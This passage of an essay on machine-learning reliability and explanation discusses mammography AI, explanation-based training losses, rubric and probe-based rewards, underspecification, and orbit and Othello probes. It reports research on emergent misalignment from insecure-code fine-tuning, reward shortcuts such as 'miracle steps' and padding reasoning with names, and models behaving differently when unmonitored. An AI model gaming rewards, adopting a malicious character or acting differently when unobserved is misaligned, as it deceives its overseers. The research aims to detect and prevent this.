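Changes in equipment and patients matter too. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women in the UK. The system recommended further tests for 6.3% of women X-rayed on one scanner and 10.9% of those X-rayed on a newer model from the same manufacturer.

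In 2023 the team ran the system alongside normal screening at two London services, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The system was still as good at ranking cancers above healthy cases, so the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

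Durán accepts that a model may be reliable only locally. But knowing a model's strategy is one way to predict where its reliability will end. Anyone who knows that Ross and colleagues' digit classifier uses the grey square can predict, without testing it, that it will fail when the square is misleading. Durán compares algorithms with microscopes, which people trust partly because their makers use the laws of optics. Those laws also help to predict when a microscope will give a misleading image, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a particular trained network has learned.

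The reliabilist can reply that there are other ways to find the limits. Kelly and colleagues watched how many women the system flagged, noticed the problem with their threshold after about two weeks, and corrected it without knowing the network's strategy.

Monitoring works less well for rare, serious errors. Humphreys argues that a face-recognition system that usually identifies the right suspect could stop counting as reliable after a single disastrous mistake. In the Swedish trial, a fault that hid a cancer in one woman in 50,000 would have added about one missed cancer to the AI group, and nobody could have distinguished it from an ordinary miss. Monitoring also depends on the model behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

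### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that when people use a model to understand the world, its opacity matters less than many philosophers think. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up in separate clusters. Anyone could follow the rule, but the model didn't explain segregation in real cities until researchers found evidence that similar preferences affect where people live. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

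She applies the same idea to Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 medical problems. Its success shows that records contain information that helps predict schizophrenia. To explain why a particular patient developed the illness, scientists would also need evidence connecting it to the cues the network uses. A list of the network's weights wouldn't provide that evidence.

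Sullivan's argument supports the reliabilist against anyone who demands full transparency. But it also supports the critic, because a high score is weak evidence of the right link if the model could have achieved it by relying on a proxy, such as a snowy background to tell wolves from dogs. To rule out such models, Sullivan suggests highlighting the parts of a picture that most affect the answer. So she thinks people need to know roughly what a model relies on, but not every detail of how it works.

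In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart is less optimistic about understanding. He argues that a network can explain its predictions only if it contains an explanation, and that scientists usually don't know whether it does. His example is networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers used hardly any scientific knowledge about weather. The reliabilist can agree, because people can use a good forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella without understanding the storm.

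### Reasons that people may be owed

Fairness is partly a matter of reliability, because researchers can measure whether a model works equally well for different groups. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences by age, ethnicity or deprivation, although some groups had too few cancers for a firm conclusion. Gommers and colleagues couldn't compare ethnic groups, because they hadn't collected the data.

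But equal error rates don't show that a model ignores ethnicity, and some people would object to a model using ethnicity even if this caused no errors. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network could identify criminals perfectly from their faces. A court that relied on it would never convict an innocent person, but defendants could still complain that the court had judged them by their faces and not by evidence of what they had done. The reliabilist can answer that the court would have excellent grounds for believing them guilty, and that whether it may punish them on those grounds is a separate question. That answer defends reliabilism as a theory of belief, but it doesn't show that reliability is enough to certify a model for use in court.

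Accountability raises a similar problem. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for a system must justify relying on its results, because errors can have moral and legal consequences. London thinks they can do this by testing the system and using it only for tasks on which it has proved reliable. But a woman whose cancer the system missed might still want to know why, and she couldn't learn that from its average error rate.

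The reliabilist and the critic can disagree about whether to certify a model even if they agree on how often it makes each kind of error, and even if the patients, machines, software and staff will stay exactly as they were in testing. If x2 in the two-cue example records a patient's race, the reliabilist would still certify both the copying model and the roundabout one, because they give every patient the same answer. A critic who thinks race should play no part in the decision would certify only the model that copies x1.

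## The view that models should be trained on reasons as well as answers

Anyone who wants to certify the copying model and reject the roundabout one has to find out which strategy a finished model uses. Some machine-learning researchers prefer to influence the strategy during training. In *explanation-based training*, a model's score depends on both its answers and the reasons attributed to them.

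Training on answers alone did not penalise the digit classifier for relying on the grey square. If training on reasons adds that penalty, the classifier can learn to use the handwriting instead.

In 2017 Ross and colleagues combined two older ideas by letting people specify which parts of each input a network should ignore. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun had shown in 1992 that networks can generalize better if training makes them less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. By 2007 other researchers were training text classifiers on the reasons that human annotators gave for their labels.

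### A loss with three terms

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the *loss* as small as possible. Ross and colleagues' loss has three parts:

loss = right answers + λ1 × right reasons + λ2 × regularization

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The third keeps the weights small, a standard precaution unrelated to reasons. The numbers λ1 and λ2 set how much the second and third terms count.

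The second term uses the *input gradient*, which is how much the model's output changes for a very small change in each part of its input. People mark the parts that shouldn't matter in a *mask*, A, which has an entry for every part of every training example. An entry of 1 means that this part should be irrelevant to this example, and 0 means that the annotator has no objection to it. The right-reasons term adds up

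(A × gradient of the summed log probabilities of all the classes)²

over every part of every example. Only the marked parts contribute, so an unannotated example counts towards the first term as usual and adds nothing to the second.

People can use the mask to tell a model what to ignore, but not what to use. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients for relevant parts of the input, but a model that is already confident in its answer should have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be otherwise. In the pneumonia case, a doctor could have told the network to ignore asthma, but not that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Ross and colleagues suggested that later versions might let people specify whether a feature should count for or against an answer.

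Choosing λ1 is also difficult. Engineers usually pick such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, the check will favour a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ1 is much higher than that, the answers have almost no effect on training, and the network does no better than guessing.

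### The penalty with two classes

For a model with two classes, we can work out the penalty by hand. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the first class, and let z be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). When z rises slightly, log p rises at a rate of 1 − p and log(1 − p) falls at a rate of p. The sum of the two therefore changes at a rate of 1 − 2p. If d is a marked feature, the gradient that the loss penalizes is

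(1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂d

Suppose ∂z/∂d = 2, so the feature has a strong effect on the log-odds. At p = 0.9 the gradient is −1.6, and squaring it gives a penalty of 2.56. At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero.

| p | How fast p itself changes with the feature | Penalized gradient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −1.96 | 3.84 |

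The penalty is largest when the model is confident and disappears when the model is undecided, even though that is when a small change in the feature affects the probability most. This doesn't matter for logistic regression, where ∂z/∂d is the same for every patient, so lowering it for the confident cases lowers it for all. In a neural network, ∂z/∂d can differ between patients, so the network could in principle keep using a forbidden feature for borderline patients with almost no penalty.

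Ross and colleagues also tried penalizing the gradient of only the predicted class's log probability, but found the sum over all classes slightly more stable. In this example, using only the predicted class would give a gradient of just 0.2 and a penalty of 0.04 at p = 0.9, so confident predictions would receive almost no penalty.

An input gradient is behavioural evidence because it describes how a model's outputs respond to its inputs. It can't distinguish between strategies that compute the same function. An arithmetic version of the roundabout formula, x2 + (x1 − x2), uses x2, but its gradient for x2 is zero because the two contributions cancel. This penalty would not help a user who has forbidden the model to consult x2.

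### What the penalty did in 2017

Ross and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew which cues were misleading. Their small colour images, called Toy Color, obeyed two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images (5% of the data), or 50 (0.2%) if every training batch included annotated images. With weaker penalties or fewer annotations, the network often learned a mixture of the two rules.

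A mask can also reduce the number of training images a network needs. When the team marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy on the corner rule with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask.

The digit classifier, trained on a dataset called Decoy MNIST, had scored 55% on the test. With the squares marked in the training pictures, it scored about 96%, the same as a network trained and tested on pictures without squares.

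Each of the 100 examples in the third dataset, Iris-Cancer, joined measurements of an iris flower to measurements of a breast tumour, so that the flower's species always matched the tumour's class. Networks averaged 92% accuracy on new examples, but only 81% when the team removed the four flower measurements from the test. Networks trained with the flower measurements marked as irrelevant did almost equally well with and without them.

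These experiments show that a penalty can make a network switch strategies when somebody knows which cue is misleading and where to find it. The pneumonia researchers could have marked asthma as a misleading cue, but they could not have marked the misleading patterns they had missed.

### Searching for other strategies

Ross and colleagues had a partial answer to this problem, a procedure called *find-another-explanation* that needs no annotations. It works as follows:

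1. Train a network without a mask.
2. In each example, mark the parts with the largest gradients. The team usually marked any part whose gradient was at least 67% of the largest.
3. Train a new network with those parts penalized, so that it has to find the answers elsewhere.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

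The result is a set of networks that may all be accurate for different reasons, and an expert can then look for one with good reasons. In effect, the procedure is a way to search for the serious rivals that many philosophers ask sceptics to produce.

On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no rule left to use and performed at chance. On Decoy MNIST, the second network was as accurate as one trained on images without squares, although nobody had marked the squares for it. The last network began to use the squares again in some pictures. On Iris-Cancer, later networks did worse than the first in training but better on the test, because they relied less on the flower features.

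The team also tried messages from two internet newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The first network associated "church" with Christianity, which makes sense, but it also associated "edu" with atheism, although "edu" is just part of many email addresses. Later networks relied on different words, most of which still made sense. They usually stayed accurate in training, but their test accuracy was unstable, so a different way of fitting the training data was not necessarily a good one.

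The procedure can find strategies that rely on different parts of the input, but it is less suited to finding strategies that use the same parts in different ways. If each digit has its own colour, for example, a network can recognize digits by colour or by shape, and both strategies depend on the same pixels.

### Penalizing what a group of features contributes

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried to solve this by changing what counts as a reason. They score how much a feature or group of features contributes to the network's output, which they calculate by splitting the result at each layer into the part that came from those features and the rest. The user sets a target for the contribution, usually zero, and the penalty grows with the distance from it.

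They tested this on handwritten digits, giving each digit from 0 to 9 its own colour in training. They reversed the colours for the test, and an ordinary network scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, so they penalized the contributions of single pixels but not those of groups. Accuracy rose to 31%, while the 2017 penalty left it at 0.2%. The network had begun to use shape, but it evidently still used colour.

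A second test used photographs of skin lesions. About half the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did, so networks learned to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. A program could find the patches by looking for colours unlike the typical skin in the dataset, so nobody had to mark them by hand. Penalizing the patches' contribution to the network's predictions during training raised the AUC on pictures without patches from 0.87 to 0.89. But leaving the patched pictures out of training gave 0.88, so much of the small improvement was available without training on reasons.

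Rieger and colleagues' most surprising result came from networks trained to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. An ordinary network would have recommended prison for 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white defendants who did not. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44% and 23%. The team then trained a network to give race *more* importance, and the rates fell to 39% and 20% with no loss of accuracy. Black and white defendants in the data differed in other ways, such as age, and a network that used race could account for these differences.

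Someone who thinks race should play no part in such decisions would say this trains the model on the wrong reasons. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that the person using the method decides which reasons are right, and that biased instructions will produce a biased model.

### Experts who correct a model as it learns

People who prepare a mask beforehand have to guess what a network might get wrong. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) let an expert see what the network has learned before correcting it. The expert sees an example with the network's answer and an explanation of that answer, and corrects whichever is wrong. The network is then trained on the corrections, and the expert sees another example.

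Their main case was a disease of sugar beet. Biologists cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on a nutrient jelly called agar, and photographed them with a camera that records many more wavelengths than the eye can see. A network told the two groups apart with 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high because about half the infected leaves had no visible symptoms.

The team checked which regions of each picture the network used. For infected leaves, it used the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but a farmer's field has no agar. A biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, and the team marked it in every picture. After retraining, the network used the leaves, and often the spots.

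The corrected network's accuracy fell to 95% on the original kind of picture. To test both networks without the clue, the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the training pictures. The original network dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average colour of the background instead, the original scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. The same correction didn't completely stop a network trained on ordinary colour photographs from using the background.

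In this experiment, the reason scored was a region of the picture, measured by the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, where it has already combined pixels into larger patterns. The biologist could say that the agar was the wrong region to rely on, but not which region would be right for an infected leaf that looked healthy. The corrected network still recognized some of these leaves. It is hard to say whether it did so for the right reasons, in the sense of fitting what experts know, because experts don't know how to recognize them.

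Schramowski and colleagues also describe a way to correct a model without scoring its explanations. If the expert says that part of a picture is irrelevant, a program makes copies of the picture with that part changed at random and the label left the same. They tested this on pictures of clothing with a misleading grey patch, where an uncorrected network scored 48% on the test set. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised the score to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, which the gradient penalty also reached.

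So more varied examples can achieve some of what explanation-based training does, as optimists about hard and varied tasks would expect. But an expert still has to know what the wrong reason is to decide which examples to make. The altered copies also work for models that have no gradients, while the penalty can be more convenient when nobody knows how to change part of an input realistically.

The team also tested whether people care about reasons by showing 106 people a simulated model that was learning to sort simple patterns. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw explanations that settled on either the correct rule or a wrong one. People who saw wrong explanations distrusted the model even when all its answers were correct.

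### Scoring written steps

Language models can write out their reasoning, so trainers can score the reasoning as well as the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two kinds of training on school arithmetic problems. *Outcome-based* training rewards a correct final answer, and *process-based* training gives feedback on every step. In process-based training, the reason is a written step, and it is good if it is correct.

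To produce the step labels, annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the language model's attempt, then marked the first serious mistake in the attempt. The steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. The researchers collected 9,856 labels this way. They also used a simpler kind of process-based training, in which the model learned to imitate solutions written by people.

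A model rewarded only for correct answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate people. But when the final answer was correct, the first model's working contained a mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second.

The best models in the study did far better, and one of their results complicates the case for scoring steps. The team trained a second model to predict from partly finished solutions whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the outcomes it had learned from. When Uesato and colleagues used this model to train the solver and select its solutions, only 3.4% of the correct answers had faulty working, compared with 3.8% when they used a model trained on the step labels. Both solvers had started from a model that imitated human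 solutions, and the annotators disagreed enough to make the difference meaningless. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to these problems, perhaps because a wrong step in simple arithmetic seldom leads to a right answer.

In harder mathematics, faulty reasoning can produce a correct answer, just as crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected errors like this from a small model trained on final answers. They focused on what they call *miracle steps*, where the correct answer suddenly appears after working that doesn't lead to it. When they made the model answer these problems without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely attempts 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. They think the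 model had probably memorized many of the answers.

Their remedy is to have a model grade the whole solution against a *rubric*, a marking scheme written for each problem. They gave the trained models 1,024 attempts at each problem in a difficult competition. The share of problems with at least one correct and soundly argued solution rose from 26.7% with training on answers to 62.6% with training on rubrics. Miracle steps became 71% less common. The model still solved some problems only by unsound reasoning, but the gap between the share of problems solved and the share solved soundly narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points.

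Mang and colleagues give one grade to a whole solution, which can reward bad steps along with good ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 18.2% of the steps in responses with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in responses with incorrect answers were right. Its method therefore scores each step separately. *FaithMed* (2026) does the same for medical questions, counting a step as good if it is faithful to the available evidence.

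Such scores create shortcuts of their own. In *LongTraceRL* (2026), a model answers questions from long documents, and its reasoning earns points for mentioning the names that a correct chain of reasoning would include. A model could collect these points by listing every name it finds, so it receives them only if its final answer is correct. Useful scores for steps can also be hard to find. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many designs and found none that worked.

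All these methods score what a model writes. Chacón Sartori compared advice with explanations and found that they often didn't match. A model might therefore learn to write a sound argument and still get its answer from memory.

### Keeping unwanted concepts out of a model

Since 2025, some researchers have scored what happens inside a language model. They often use a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal values whether a concept is present. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize false factual claims, using labels from a larger model that could search the web. When a probe flagged a claim, the model they were training had to keep, withdraw or correct it, and other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. The trained model made 58% fewer false claims when run with the probes, and scoring changes with probes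 cost about a ninetieth as much as asking the larger model.

The probes read the internal values of a frozen copy of the original model, so they score whether a correction looks true based on those values, not why the model being trained made it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses probes in training to discourage toxic language.

Other researchers penalize changes inside the model they are training. Many of them study *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions about ethics, history and personal advice. This didn't happen when they presented the same code as teaching material.

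This is another case where a finite set of tests can't determine what a model has learned. A model can fit the insecure code by learning a narrow habit or by taking on a malicious character, which would be the wrong reason. The two differ only on questions outside the training data.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, look for this character with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that redescribes a layer's internal values as a combination of many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They compared a model before and after it became misaligned and picked out the features that had changed most. They then intervened on these features, keeping one only if strengthening the change made the original model misaligned and reversing it made the misaligned model behave better. Kevin McCain's account of basing requires this kind of evidence.

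They chose 20 features and trained the original model again with a penalty on them. If a feature had risen in the misaligned model, the penalty is

(value in the new model − value in the original model)²

when the difference is positive, and zero otherwise. A feature that goes from 0.2 to 0.7 costs 0.25, and one that falls to 0.1 costs nothing. For features that had fallen, the penalty applies to further falls. The model can still use a concept as much as it did before, but it has to pay to use it more.

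Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that training a model to give bad financial advice made 40% of its answers to general test questions misaligned. A moderate penalty on 20 of the model's internal features reduced this to 21%. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Penalising the same features also reduced misalignment when the model learned to give other kinds of bad advice or write insecure code. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six subjects, and the model still did nearly as well at the narrow task it was trained on. Misalignment gradually came back if training went on for longer.

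*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a similar penalty to protect a model's safety training while it learns to reason. The method measures how far the model's internal values have moved along a direction associated with safety, and penalizes movement either way.

These methods require someone to know which concept is unwanted. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find it without labels. They train the model once in the ordinary way and look for the strongest single pattern in how its weights changed. When the training data is insecure code, they expect this pattern to reflect the unwanted character, because every example pushes the model towards the same character. Learning to write the code involves many different skills, so the changes it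 causes are spread over many patterns.

They then discard that model and start again from the original. At each step of training, they remove the part of the update that follows the pattern. If an update were 3 units along the pattern and 4 units in another direction, only the 4 units would remain. This stops training from strengthening the concept but leaves it in the model, where it may be useful for other purposes.

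For insecure code, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to zero, excluding incoherent responses. The model still wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also trained a model on financial advice from Reddit, chosen so that 70% of it leaned politically right. On unrelated political questions, the chance of a right-leaning answer rose from 34% to 47% with ordinary training, but only to 40% with their method. Their method also led to better financial advice than ordinary training did, although both versions gave worse advice than the original model.

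Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest pattern will be close to the unwanted concept if the concept is the same in every example, the task is varied, and the concept produces much larger changes than the task. If the task produces the strongest pattern instead, the method will block some of what the model was supposed to learn. They therefore suggest that someone who knows the subject should inspect the pattern and decide whether to remove it.

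## Do equally accurate networks really use different strategies?

Scoring a model's reasons is worthwhile only if different strategies can produce the same correct answers. Sceptics think this is always possible, while optimists think that hard enough tasks allow almost no choice of strategy. Researchers can investigate by training networks that do equally well on the usual test and then looking for differences between them.

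### Same score, different rules

Some of the first clear evidence came from *language inference*, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by using the grammar, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second.

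McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models on sentence pairs where word-matching gives the wrong answer, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The standard training data contained 2,158 pairs that supported the word-matching rule and only 261 that contradicted it. Four models that did well on the ordinary test mostly scored below 10% on pairs where word-matching and similar rules fail, while guessing would have scored 50%.

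The same training can also produce networks with different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT for this task 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the part that gives the final answer. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores on pairs that swapped subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

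Cao and Yamins's landscape, where height stands for performance, would have at least two peaks for this task. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) places the networks that used grammar and those that mostly ignored word order in separate regions of the landscape. Newer models still have trouble with small changes. *MERGE* (2025) tested models on slightly altered versions of language-inference problems, and most scored below their original accuracy when a problem counted as correct only if they got more than about half of its versions right.

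D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the problem is widespread. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on new data similar to the training data. Those models may still behave differently on other data. A network with a better rule can then score just as well as one with a worse rule, and which one the engineers get depends on chance. The asthma rule was a different problem, because it improved predictions on the hospital's records, so retraining on the same records would probably have produced it again.

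D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times from different random starting weights. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A larger network that had first trained on many more pictures varied less on pixelated photographs (0.8 points) but more on low-contrast ones (1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller network). They also found that the accuracy of ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

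Networks that give different answers to the same questions compute different functions, so they can't all be using the same strategy. An optimist can reply that these tasks were too easy, since word-matching seldom gave wrong answers on the language data. Predicting planetary motion looks like a better test of the optimist's view, because it is hard to see what shortcut would work.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

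In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of gravity. The force between two bodies is

F = G × m1 × m2 ÷ r²

where m1 and m2 are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both men could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's law also applies to falling objects and tides.

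Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only to predict positions would learn Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers.

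The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

Vafa and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the network (trained it further) for a new task, which was to give the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They supplied the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and the network's answers for the rest were poor.

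The network failed even though it had the information it needed. The researchers had rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. The network couldn't have worked out the mass from the positions, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. After the rescaling, it needed only the planet's direction and distance from the sun, and it could have calculated both from the coordinates it received.

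In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They took five samples of its predictions and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted each sample. The program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), and three of the five left out distance. As a check, the team repeated the procedure with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

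The five formulas don't show that the network was calculating cosines. A program that has to fit a formula to bad predictions will return one, but that formula may have little to do with how the network made the predictions. The test does show that the network hadn't learned anything that made Newton's law easy to pick up.

The team also gave a small version of the test to three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten of the 450 force values, but wasn't told that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. This result is weaker evidence about what the models had learned, because they may have been able to calculate the forces but failed to recognize the unlabelled values as forces.

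### What a network learns next

The force test is an example of what Vafa and colleagues call an *inductive bias probe*. A learning system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some kinds of function rather than others when both fit the data. If a network has learned how some part of the world works, it should tend towards functions consistent with that knowledge when it learns a new task from a few examples. The probe checks this using only the network's inputs and outputs.

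A simple case shows how the probe works. Imagine someone walking along a line of five positions, starting at the first and at each step moving left, moving right or staying put. A network learns to predict legal moves from many recorded walks. The researchers want to know whether it keeps track of the walker's position, so they take these steps:

1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
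2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 walks, each with the label of its final position.
3. Ask the copy to label other walks.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

"Right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end at the second position. A network that tracks position should give them the same label, and should often give different labels to walks that end at different positions. Vafa and colleagues score each property separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for none. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every walk the same label would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

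Every network tested on this task chose legal moves 100% of the time. Yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. So two designs with perfect scores for legal moves had quite different tendencies when they learned something new.

For the orbits, the researchers used labels that were simple functions of a planet's position, velocity and mass. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

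### Enough of the board to play

Vafa and colleagues also used the probe on Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a 64-square grid and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. They trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the network scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

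The likely reason is that different boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. A network fine-tuned to draw the board often put some discs in the wrong places but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. Training had rewarded the network for identifying legal moves and did not penalize errors that left those moves unchanged. This fits Nayebi's warning that nobody can infer that a system makes a distinction its task never tests.

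In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) is more favourable, concluding from earlier work that an Othello-playing transformer had learned a model of the board and used it to choose moves. In that work, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to infer the board from the transformer's internal values, and it got about 98% of the squares right. When they altered those values to represent a different board, the transformer's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have reached that board.

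The two results are compatible. A network can use a nearly complete representation of the board to choose its moves, yet not rely on that representation when it learns unrelated labels from 100 examples. Even in Vafa and colleagues' experiments, training on games helped with some new tasks. When they trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs, one already trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. A low score on the probe is therefore evidence that a network doesn't readily build on any world model it has, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks one. The strength of this evidence depends on how much fine-tuning draws on what a network has already learned.

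### Ellipses or forces

The orbit result did not show what the network was doing instead of calculating forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure and found that the network's design strongly affected its strategy.

Liu and colleagues began with how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, much as a language model has a symbol for each word. The network therefore started training with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It partly learned this, but after training its internal map of space was still badly distorted, and a circular orbit appeared on it as four fuzzy clouds. This distortion would give the network trouble with a law that depends on distance.

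Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, using simulations of one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They added small random errors to the past positions during training. Without these errors, a small mistake in one prediction led to larger mistakes later, and the predicted planet often crashed into the sun or flew away.

The networks now predicted orbits well, but those that could see a long stretch of the past still didn't represent forces precisely. The researchers then varied the *context*, the number of past positions that the network could use for each prediction. They had a good reason to try a context of only two. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on where it is and how fast it is moving, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. For a short time step,

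next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, and the time step is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. The first two terms give (1.020, 0.199), where the planet would go if no force acted on it. Gravity pulls it 0.2² × 1 = 0.040 towards the sun, so the prediction is (0.980, 0.199). This matches the true position to three decimal places.

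Fitting an ellipse by geometry alone also takes three positions, even if the sun's place at one focus is known. Limiting the context to two positions therefore blocks the most obvious way of predicting orbits without forces.

To find out what each network represented, Liu and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of its internal values could reproduce the force on the planet, and how well one could reproduce the ellipse's size, shape and direction. These are the approximate R² scores:

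| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.1% for an R² of 0.999. Between these two extremes, the networks represented ellipses better and forces worse as the context grew longer.

These scores show what information the networks contained, but not whether they used it. Liu and colleagues don't report altering the internal representation of the force or ellipse to see whether the predictions changed, which is how Li and colleagues tested the Othello board. We also can't infer from these results what Vafa and colleagues' original network was doing, because it had a poor map of space and the evidence for ellipses comes from the new networks.

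### Better predictions from the shallower strategy

The networks with a long context also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues think this is because an error in any one point hardly affects an ellipse fitted to many points. Such an error has more effect on a network that works from the last two positions, and the network then uses its inaccurate prediction to make the next one.

An engineer who chose the network with the lowest error would therefore have chosen the one that represented ellipses over the one that represented Newton's more fundamental forces. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that better prediction will lead to deeper understanding. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the ellipse network was given 50 times as many past positions. A network that estimated the planet's position and velocity from all 100 points and then calculated forces might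 have done equally well, but training didn't produce one.

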